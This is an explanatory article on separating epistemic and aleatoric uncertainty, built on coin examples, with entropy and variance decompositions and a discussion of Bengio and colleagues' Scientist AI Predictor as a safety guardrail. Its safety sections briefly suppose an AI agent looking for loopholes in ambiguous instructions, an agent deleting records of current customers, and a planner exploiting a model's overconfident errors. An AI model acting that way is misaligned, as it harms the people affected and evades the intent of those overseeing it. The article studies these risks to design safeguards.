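# Separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in probabilistic world models

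## What is the difference between uncertainty about theories and noise within a theory?

A probabilistic world model holds one or more theories about how some part of the world works, such as how a disease spreads, gives each theory a weight, and uses them to predict what will happen. The predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. There may be too little evidence to settle which theory is right, which is called epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge. Or the right theory may leave the outcome partly to chance, as a theory of dice does, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for a dice player. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but watching more rolls of a die already known to be fair doesn't make the next roll easier to predict.

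### Two coins with the same forecast

Coin A is fair, and everybody knows it. Coin B lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and nobody has any reason to favour one possibility over the other.

Coin A lands heads with probability 0.5. Coin B lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two values are equally likely, so its overall chance of heads on the next flip is also 0.5. A forecaster who may report only one number has to report the same number for both coins.

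Now suppose that each coin lands heads once. Nothing changes for coin A, because its bias was never in doubt. For coin B the head is evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes how much. The rule needs a few terms:

- A *theory* is one complete hypothesis, which gives a probability to every outcome of interest. Coin A has one theory and coin B has two.
- The *prior* is the weight on a theory before the data come in, here 0.5 for each theory of coin B.
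- The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under a theory. For a single head it is 0.9 under the 90% theory and 0.1 under the 10% theory.
- The *posterior* is the weight on a theory after the data come in.

Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales, so that the weights again sum to one:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}{\sum_{\text{all theories}} P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}$$

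For the 90% theory the product is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and for the 10% theory it is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The sum is 0.5, so the posterior weights are $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$ and $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. (The sum in the denominator is the forecast of heads from before the flip. A theory gains weight when it gave the observed outcome a higher probability than the theories did on average.)

The new forecast for coin B is the average of the two theories' forecasts under the new weights:

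$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Statisticians call this average the *posterior predictive*. One flip has moved it from 0.5 to 0.82, while the forecast for coin A has stayed at 0.5. Further flips will keep changing this average but leave the forecast for coin A at 0.5.

| Flips so far | Weight on the 90% theory | Coin B: forecast of heads | Coin A: forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
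| none | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one head | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| two heads | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.50 |
| three heads | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.50 |
| one head, one tail | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each head multiplies the odds on the 90% theory by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so a head and a tail cancel. If the coin is of the 90% kind, ten flips give nine heads and one tail on average, and that record puts the odds at about 43 million to one. But the forecast probability of heads never exceeds 0.9, because the remaining 10% chance of tails is part of the theory itself and more flips can't remove it.

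### Total uncertainty and its two sources

*Total uncertainty* is the uncertainty of the posterior predictive, including both its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Entropy measures it in bits, based on how spread out the distribution is. Before the first flip, both coins have a total entropy of one bit, the maximum for an event with two outcomes. All of coin A's uncertainty is aleatoric. About 0.47 bits of coin B's uncertainty is aleatoric, because either theory gives the less likely side a one-in-ten chance, and the other 0.53 bits or so is epistemic. Coin B is in one sense more predictable, because a person who learned which kind it was could call nine flips out of ten, while nobody can do better than five out of ten with coin A.

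In other cases, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may well put 50% on each answer, as for a coin flip, but looking the word up in a dictionary removes the uncertainty. Most real forecasts lie between the dictionary question and coin A, and the probability alone is a poor guide to where. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from very little data. They concede that the source of the uncertainty might not matter when somebody must decide at once. It can matter when the person is free to wait, gather evidence or decline.

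Data remove epistemic uncertainty faster when the theories' predictions are further apart. Suppose coin B lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time. One head would then move the weight on the 51% theory from 0.5 to 0.51 and the forecast from 0.5 to 0.5002. To reach the 0.9 weight that a single head gave before, heads would have to outnumber tails by 55, which takes a 51% coin about 2,750 flips on average. Here almost all the uncertainty about the next flip is aleatoric, even though we have no idea which theory is right. Uncertainty about theories matters for a prediction only to the extent that the theories disagree about it.

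*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the more natural example of an unfamiliar coin that might be fair or slightly biased in either direction. The theories are then a range of possible biases, and their weights form a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions. This distribution is entirely at 0.5 for coin A and split between 0.9 and 0.1 for coin B. For the unfamiliar coin, it starts as a broad hump and narrows with every flip. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the rate as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ flips, so halving the error in the estimated bias takes four times as many flips.

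### From coins to world models

An epidemic model has the same structure but more parts, including quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how much a lockdown reduces transmission. *Mathematical Modeling of "Chronic" Infectious Diseases* describes how Bayesian modellers run the model many times with different values for these quantities and weight each run in proportion to how well it fits the observed epidemic. Each set of values is a theory in the sense used for the coins, and the fit serves as the likelihood. The differences between the projections of well-fitting sets are epistemic uncertainty. Many such models also include chance events, so two runs with identical values can give different results, and the spread between those runs is aleatoric uncertainty.

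*Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* separates the same two sources in a model that simulates individual people, under the names parameter uncertainty and intrinsic uncertainty. It adds a source that the coins do not have, which it calls model-form uncertainty: the structure of the model may be wrong, for instance because a route of transmission is missing from it. Modellers cannot find such an error by varying the inputs. They need independent observations or a rival model. (The general name for the case in which the true process is not among the theories considered is *misspecification*.)

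Epidemics also show why aleatoric uncertainty can be harder to pin down than epistemic uncertainty. We can measure a coin's randomness by flipping it a thousand times, but as Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023) observe in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, we only ever see a single epidemic. They instead calculate its intrinsic randomness from a mathematical description of how each case gives rise to further cases. They also report that most frameworks for assessing infectious disease risk consider only epistemic uncertainty. In any world model, aleatoric uncertainty is likewise always computed from the model's theories, which is one reason the boundary between the two kinds can move when somebody changes the model.

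In AI research, "world model" often has a looser meaning. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* that understanding, in contemporary world models, often means accurately predicting future observations or a compressed internal version of them. Their system instead infers explicit theories in the form of small programs. This matters for uncertainty because, if a system outputs only a forecast of 0.5, the coin could be A or B, and an observer can't tell which without separate theories or some substitute for them.

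The AI proposal closest to the coin example is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would answer questions and pursue no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about the causes of the data and weights them by their posterior, and its "inference machine", a neural network, estimates the posterior predictive for any question a user asks. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes the result as several possible answers with their probabilities, rather than a single answer. The prior favours simple theories by falling exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If it halves with each bit, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, so the two end up with equal weight only if the data are about a thousand times more probable under the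 longer theory.

The coin calculation took two multiplications, but nobody can list every theory of the world and add up the terms, so Bengio and colleagues want a neural network to approximate the sum. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the necessary methods only on theories in narrow domains, with descriptions short enough for a small network to generate, and have not yet shown how the methods scale.

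### Neural networks that hold more than one theory

An ordinary neural network represents a single theory. Training settles on one value for each of its parameters (also called weights, but unrelated to the weights on theories), and the network then returns one set of probabilities for each input. There are two common ways to make networks represent several theories.

A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task. Engineers average the networks' predictions and treat the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. In an idealised version of the coin example, every network would return 0.5 for coin A, while for coin B about half would return 0.9 and the others 0.1. The procedure does not guarantee that the networks are distributed according to the posterior. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) does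 not count deep ensembles as truly Bayesian for the related reason that the networks are different local optima, the points where separate training runs settled.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed setting. Engineers start with a prior over the parameters, update it on the training data by Bayes' rule to get a posterior, and predict by averaging over all the settings, as in the calculation of 0.82 above. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the exact posterior intractable for all but the simplest networks, so working versions rely on approximations of varying quality.

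### Where the terms come from

The idea that probability has two sides is as old as the mathematics of probability. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking dated the modern concept to the decade around 1660. The book's second chapter, *Duality* (in the 2006 edition), dates the first published textbook, by Huygens, to 1657, and the first mention of numerical measurements of something called "probability", in the *Port Royal Logic*, to 1662. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, summarises Hacking's finding that the word stood from the beginning for both a degree of belief and an objective chance or tendency in things, which makes probability a "Janus-faced" concept. Shells and Pebbles' *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (2016) adds that Hacking's first book, a 1965 study of statistical inference, had left him dissatisfied that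 writers typically failed to keep the two apart. The duality had faded for a time in the eighteenth century, when, according to Suárez, thinkers impressed by Newton's mechanics came to see the world as deterministic and probability as merely a sign of imperfect knowledge. On that view even coin A involves only epistemic uncertainty, since a complete account of the toss would give the result.

Much of the later work on measurement is based on a quantity from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure how much an experimenter can learn about an unknown parameter, starting from a prior over its possible values. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. By his measure, a flip of coin A provides no information because there is nothing left to learn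 about the coin, while a flip of coin B provides a good deal. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report that "Lindley's measure" is widely used in statistics, including for designing experiments.

*Dive into Deep Learning* traces the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to the literature on mechanical modelling. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) reports that a few machine-learning researchers were using them by 2012, and that they became more popular after three works by Yarin Gal and his co-authors. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), presented total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A 2017 paper by Gal and colleagues tied that sum to information-theoretic quantities that go back to Lindley. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian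 Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied the distinction to image recognition. Its network labelled each pixel of a street scene, and the aleatoric estimate rose at the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. In one case where the network missed a footpath, the epistemic estimate was high but the aleatoric one was not.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that the popular account that grew out of this work uses each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can mean the randomness in the process that produced the data, or the average randomness within the theories a model holds. These two quantities are equal for coin A. But if coin B in fact landed heads 70% of the time, the noise in its flips would match neither of the theories about it.

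## Why should an AI built to give safe answers track its uncertainty about theories?

An AI that screens actions for danger has to estimate the probability of harm, and the evidence will often fit more than one theory about what an action would do. Suppose heads on coin B means harm, and the record is one head and one tail, which fits both theories equally well. The chance of harm is 0.9 under the 90% theory and 0.1 under the 10% theory. An operator who blocks any action with a chance of harm above 0.2 would block this one under the first theory and allow it under the second.

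Ordinary training may keep only one of the two. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, looks for parameters that make the training data as probable as possible, and by that score a network loses nothing by putting all its weight on a single theory. If each training run settles on one theory at random, half the runs allow the action. In half of those cases the coin is really of the 90% kind, so a quarter of such actions go ahead with a 90% chance of harm. The average over both theories is 0.5, which stops all of them. (It also stops the actions whose real chance of harm is only 0.1, which is the price of not knowing.)

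*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) argues on safety grounds that when two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, Scientist AI should report the overall probability of harm rather than pick an explanation arbitrarily. The paper adds that overconfidence does more damage when another system plans with the model. A planner searches for the actions that the model rates best, and some of these will be "false treasures", which look good only because the model is wrong about them. A few overconfident errors that would hardly matter if actions were chosen at random can then determine what the planner does.

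### How the weights enter the argument

The 2025 paper's remedy is to train a single network to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so that it covers every plausible theory and not just the best one. Each theory describes causes and effects, and how often the network generates each one represents the uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network instead has a distribution over its own parameters.

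The weighted average can give a low probability of harm even when a theory that fits the data predicts harm with certainty. If the prior halves with every extra bit, and that theory is ten bits longer than a rival that fits equally well but predicts no harm, its weight is only about 0.001 and it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the average. Whether that stops the action depends on the threshold, which might reasonably be that low for a catastrophe but not for a spoiled document. A stricter rule would use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible, instead of the average.

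Theories can be any length, so that the true one isn't ruled out for being complicated. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. If the language has a short word for some mechanism, every theory that uses that mechanism is shorter. Bengio and his co-authors call the choice of language important and leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

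### Ambiguous instructions

The same reasoning covers uncertainty about what people mean. Suppose that a company tells an AI agent to delete its old customer records, and the agent proposes to delete everything from before 2020. If "old" refers to the age of the record, this is what the company wants. If it refers to former customers, the agent would destroy the files of people who still have accounts. Say that the first reading has a weight of 0.7 and a 1% chance of serious harm, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and a 90% chance. The overall chance of harm is

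$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.277$$

A system that had settled on the likelier reading would report 1%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a guardrail that can reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some sufficiently plausible readings. This matters most when a capable agent is looking for loopholes, because a loophole is an action that the intended reading forbids but another reading permits.

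Uncertainty about meaning is epistemic, since a question to the company would settle it. No such question helps with coin A.

### A Predictor trained towards the posterior

The 2025 paper contains no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" might be 0.05.

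Each probability the Predictor gives should match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and a fixed set of training data. The training objective must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, because that could teach it to steer events instead of forecasting them.

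The form of the data also affects what the system can be unsure about. A preparation step, which the paper calls contextualization, records measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and nearly everything else as somebody's claim, with the source and date. If a forum post states that coin B is of the 90% kind, the data record only that somebody posted this, and the coin's kind remains an open question with its own probability. A language model trained to continue text learns what people would write about the coin, which may differ from the truth.

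This is still a design. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm and leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

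### Epistemic caution

A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, so the paper needs a way to say which errors matter most. It singles out confidence that the posterior does not support. Write $Q$ for the Predictor's probability of a statement, $P$ for the posterior's, and $\rho$ (rho) for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strictness of the test. The Predictor fails on a question if

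$$Q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P > \rho$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is under 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is over 10%. A Predictor has *epistemic caution* at that level if the share of questions on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

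| Posterior | Predictor | Failure at $\rho = 0.1$? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.97 | yes |
| 0.92 | 0.97 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | no |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | no |

The fourth row looks like a serious error, but it passes the test at $\rho = 0.1$ because 0.94 falls just short of the 0.95 cut-off. It fails at $\rho = 0.2$, where the cut-offs are 0.9 and 0.8. Full epistemic caution requires that there be no failures at any level. A little algebra shows that the Predictor fails at some level exactly when it gives either the statement or its negation less than half the probability that the posterior does.

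After coin B lands heads once and tails once, a Predictor that has settled on the 10% theory gives heads a probability of 0.1, where the posterior gives 0.5, so it fails at some levels. After a single head, a Predictor that has settled on the 90% theory gives tails 0.1, where the posterior gives 0.18. Because 0.1 is more than half of 0.18, this Predictor passes at every level, even though it has also dropped a theory. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also passes at every level, so caution alone is enough to pass. The paper's definition of an accurate Predictor also requires it to approach the posterior and to cover the intended meaning of the question.

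Work on simulation-based inference independently supports treating overconfidence as the worse error. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) deals with scientists who use neural networks to approximate posteriors over a simulator's settings, and includes a chapter based on a 2022 paper by Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues. They accept that such approximations will never be perfect. They consider discarding a theory that might be true much more damaging than failing to discard a false one, so they prefer an approximation that is too unsure to one that is too sure.

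Bengio and colleagues prove that their Predictor will have epistemic caution, but the short proof depends almost entirely on one assumption. Any failure at level 0.1 involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. They assume that, with enough training, gaps of any given size become rare among the questions users ask, so the failures become rare too. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on unusual questions, and they suggest extra conservatism where safety is critical. This is a weakness for a guardrail, because the questions it is needed for may well be unusual. The problem is worse if an attacker chooses the questions, and they leave adversarial queries outside the paper's scope.

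### When the system gives no answer

A user who wants a verdict instead of a number can set two thresholds, so that the system returns "True" for probabilities near one, "False" for those near zero and "Unknown" for the rest. The system returns "Unknown" for both coin A and coin B, and the user can't tell from that answer whether more evidence would help.

The code around the Predictor can also withhold a number. It returns a "noprediction" symbol when the Predictor forecasts that releasing the number would make a harmful event more likely than withholding it would. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the procedure's chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system declines to answer.

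The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% increases them by only 0.04, so the guardrail is much more sensitive to a small absolute increase when harm is unlikely. The guardrail responds to predicted harm, not to uncertainty itself, so a harmless question about coin A still gets its answer of 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty affects the harm estimate, which should average over theories and over interpretations of the word "harm".

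Withholding an answer is a safe default only if withholding it causes no harm. The paper assumes a setting where this holds and notes that abstention needs separate analysis where it carries its own risks, as it might for a system that warns a hospital about failing equipment.

The paper also advises abstaining in safety-critical uses when the uncertainty of the approximation itself is large, but it does not provide a measure of that uncertainty.

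### Error from limited computation

Suppose the training data include a log of a million flips of coin B, but nobody has counted the heads. The log is enough to determine which kind of coin it is, so the posterior has practically no epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster without the time to count still has to guess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the forecaster's remaining uncertainty *computational uncertainty*, because more computation would reduce it without new data. It is the gap between the value implied by the data and the value the network has computed.

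Some of this error is a matter of detail, as when the network has found roughly the right theory but not its best version. Bengio and his co-authors think engineers could handle such errors by putting confidence intervals around the estimates and lowering the threshold for harm accordingly. The 2026 paper gives the arithmetic. If the Predictor's answers lie within 0.03 of the posterior, and an operator wants the posterior probability of harm to be below 0.10, the operator should accept only answers below 0.07. This method requires a known error bound, but Bengio and his co-authors leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work.

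A network may also miss a theory. The 2025 paper compares the search for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, which gives only the height of the spot where the searcher is standing. The searcher can't be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. If the network never finds the 90% theory for coin B, it will forecast 0.1 with no sign of uncertainty. The averaging argument then fails, because an average over the theories it found can be as overconfident as a single theory. A partial remedy is to supply the network with every theory that scientists have already proposed, though this guards against known dangers better than new ones.

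Limited computation also affects the weights a network gives to theories. The laws of quantum physics are short and accurate, but nobody can use them to calculate the behaviour of a large molecule exactly. A network that can't work out a theory's predictions will underestimate how well the theory fits the data, and so will give more weight to approximations that need less computation, such as those of chemistry. This is usually sensible, but it could be dangerous if a harm shows up only in the full calculation.

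A Predictor could in principle report some of its uncertainty about theories. For example, the data and the prior determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6" is true, so giving it a probability of 0.7 would reflect a lack of computation. However, the same imperfect network produces that estimate, and a network that has missed a theory may well be confident about the wrong interval.

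### A guarantee relative to the posterior

Even a Predictor with unlimited computation would match only the posterior, and the posterior can be wrong. Suppose that coin B is in fact of the 90% kind but the first flip lands tails, which happens one time in ten. The posterior now gives the 90% theory a weight of 0.1, and the forecast of heads is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

If heads still means harm and the operator still blocks anything above 0.2, the action goes ahead without any malfunction, even though the true chance of harm is 0.9. The Predictor has reported the posterior exactly and passed the test of epistemic caution at every level.

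Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. By "honest" they mean that the prior and the data determine the answers and no goal distorts them, so an honest answer can still be mistaken. Their safety theorem also measures danger by the posterior, and they treat whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect a hazard as a separate question. The theorem addresses the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to allow some serious harm, and it does not cover harm from ignorance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. One assumption is that the true theory is among those considered. If it is not, the posterior can be confidently wrong however much data is available.

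The guardrail can't catch these mistakes, because it takes its harm estimates from the same Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests supplementing the Predictor's assessments with different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of it.

### Can the Predictor tell coin A from coin B?

Before any flips, even a perfect Predictor returns 0.5 for both coins. The system tracks uncertainty about theories to calculate the average, but the average doesn't show that uncertainty. The paper has no result on whether a user could recover it, though its definitions allow some inferences.

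Questions about the posterior itself don't help. "The posterior probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6" is true of both coins.

The Explainer, a second trained component, is a more promising place to look. It proposes statements that are relevant to a question but whose truth nobody has observed directly. The Predictor samples whether each statement is true, makes a forecast on that basis, repeats the process, and returns the average forecast. For coin B, the Explainer might propose "this coin is of the 90% kind". The statement would be true in about half the samples, giving a forecast of 0.9, and false in the others, giving 0.1. For coin A, every sample would give 0.5. Anyone who kept the individual forecasts, and not just their average, could tell the coins apart.

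The spread of the forecasts measures epistemic uncertainty only if the Explainer's statements are about the coin's lasting properties and not the details of one toss. The paper allows any statement that helps to explain the outcome, which for coin A might be "the coin will turn over an even number of times in the air". Forecasts that assume this statement is true or false would swing between nearly 1 and nearly 0, and coin A would seem to have more epistemic uncertainty than coin B. The paper's causal models do separate mechanisms from random noise, but the definition of the Explainer doesn't require it to keep the two separate. If the Explainer proposes nothing about the coin's kind, the samples for coin B may all be 0.5 as well.

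A simpler method is to put the first flip's result in the question's context and ask for the probability that the second lands heads. If the first flip landed heads, the posterior answer is 0.5 for coin A and 0.82 for coin B, and the user doesn't need to know the rival theories. The difference also appears in questions about several flips. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for coin A and 17% for coin B, because if the 90% theory is right, it applies to every flip. If a disaster required ten failures that behaved like heads on coin B, an operator who multiplied the single-flip probabilities would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 180. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about their guardrail, which checks one answer at a time. Answers that are acceptable separately could add up to a larger risk, so somebody must also check the whole sequence.

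The method works only if the Predictor's answers to different questions are consistent with each other, and the paper acknowledges that a real Predictor will never represent a fully consistent probability distribution. A jump from 0.5 to 0.82 should still be noticeable. But if the coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, one head changes the prediction so little that approximation error could easily hide the change.

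## How is total uncertainty divided into two parts?

Each theory's forecast and weight are enough to divide the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The usual calculation uses entropy and gives 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty for coin B. Another uses variance.

### The entropy decomposition

If a forecast gives an outcome probability $p$, the *surprise* of that outcome is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 0.1 has about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy is the average surprise that the forecast itself implies:

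$$H(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}$$

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, this is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits.

Now write $w_t$ for the weight on theory $t$, $p_t(y)$ for the probability it gives to outcome $y$, and $\bar p(y)$ for the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The total uncertainty is $H(\bar p)$. Since $\bar p(y) = \sum_t w_t\,p_t(y)$, we can write it as a sum over theories:

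$$H(\bar p) = \sum_t w_t \sum_y p_t(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{\bar p(y)}$$

The inner sum is the average surprise of somebody who forecasts with $\bar p$ when theory $t$ is true. Part of that surprise would remain even if the forecaster used $p_t$, and the rest comes from having to use the average:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\bar p(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p_t(y)} + \log_2\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

Putting this into the previous line gives the decomposition:

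$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_t w_t\,H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_t w_t \sum_y p_t(y)\,\log_2\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the theories' own predictions. The epistemic part is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the theory, which is the expected drop in the outcome's entropy from learning which theory is true. Its inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so the epistemic part is zero whenever all the theories make the same prediction.

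Coin A has a single theory, so $p_t$ and $\bar p$ are the same and the whole bit is aleatoric. For coin B the total is also 1 bit, but each theory has an entropy of 0.469, which leaves 0.531. Calculating the epistemic part directly gives the same answer, since for the 90% theory

$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531$$

and the 10% theory gives the same value by symmetry.

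### What the next flip reveals about the theory

Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic part is also the amount by which we expect the next flip to reduce the entropy over the theories. Before any flips, the entropy over coin B's two theories is 1 bit. Either result leaves weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the flip removes 0.531 bits.

The epistemic part also equals the expected drop in entropy over the theories when their weights are unequal. After one head, the forecast for coin B is 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Subtracting the aleatoric part, 0.469, leaves an epistemic part of 0.211. The entropy over the theories is now also 0.469. A second head, which has probability 0.82, would reduce it to 0.095, and a tail would return it to 1. The expected entropy after the second flip is therefore 0.258, a drop of 0.211 bits.

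The measure came from theoretical work on which data to collect. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) applied Lindley's measure of how much can be learned from an experiment to learning systems. He derived three criteria for choosing data, depending on what the data should be informative about. He warned that all three assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this might prove to be their main weakness.

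The theory side is hard to compute for large models because the posterior over a network's parameters has so many dimensions that its entropy is usually intractable, and the learner would have to update the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) avoids both problems by calculating the same quantity from the outcomes, as in the decomposition above. This requires only one posterior and, for yes-or-no questions, only the entropies of two-outcome distributions. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the question on which the average forecast is most uncertain while the forecasts of the individual theories are confident.

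BALD would select coin B. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, scores only total uncertainty, so it gives both coins 1 bit. It was designed for problems with the same noise everywhere, where the aleatoric part doesn't affect the ranking. When the noise varies, the method can keep selecting the noisiest cases, such as flips of coin A.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, extended the decomposition to Bayesian neural networks with complicated noise. Their networks have an extra random input that represents unobserved influences, so a single setting of the parameters can predict a wide spread of outcomes. In one test, they trained a network on 750 points from a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length, with most of the points in three clusters. Epistemic uncertainty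 was highest where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. Over 150 rounds, choosing new data by epistemic uncertainty led to better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty, both on this problem and on a simulated control task. The results were about equal on a third problem, where the two quantities behaved alike.

### The variance decomposition

When outcomes are numbers, variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can replace entropy. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a coin with bias $p$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$.

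Let $Y$ be the outcome, $m_t$ the mean under theory $t$, and $\bar m$ the overall mean. The distance from the overall mean is the sum of two steps:

$$Y - \bar m = (Y - m_t) + (m_t - \bar m)$$

To get the variance, square both sides and average over outcomes and theories. The cross term, $2(Y - m_t)(m_t - \bar m)$, averages to zero, because within each theory $Y$ lies on average exactly at $m_t$. What remains is the law of total variance:

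$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid t)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t(m_t)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Coin B has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ under either theory, and each theory's mean lies 0.4 from the overall mean, which adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$, for a total of 0.25. Coin A has the same total, but all of it is aleatoric.

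| Case | Entropy in bits: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| Coin B, no flips | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| Coin B, one head | 0.680 = 0.469 + 0.211 | 0.148 = 0.09 + 0.058 |
| Coin B, two heads | 0.499 = 0.469 + 0.030 | 0.098 = 0.09 + 0.008 |
| Coin B, one head and one tail | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
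| Coin with a 51% or 49% bias | 1 = 0.9997 + 0.0003 | 0.25 = 0.2499 + 0.0001 |

New data is guaranteed to reduce the epistemic part only on average, so a single observation can increase it. After one head, coin B's epistemic entropy is 0.211. Its expected value after another flip is 0.12, but there is an 18% chance that the flip lands tails and raises it back to 0.531.

Variance has squared units, so a forecast in degrees has a variance in degrees squared. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root of each term to return to the original units, but the square roots of the two parts then don't add up to the square root of the total. For coin B, the parts become 0.3 and 0.4, and the total becomes 0.5.

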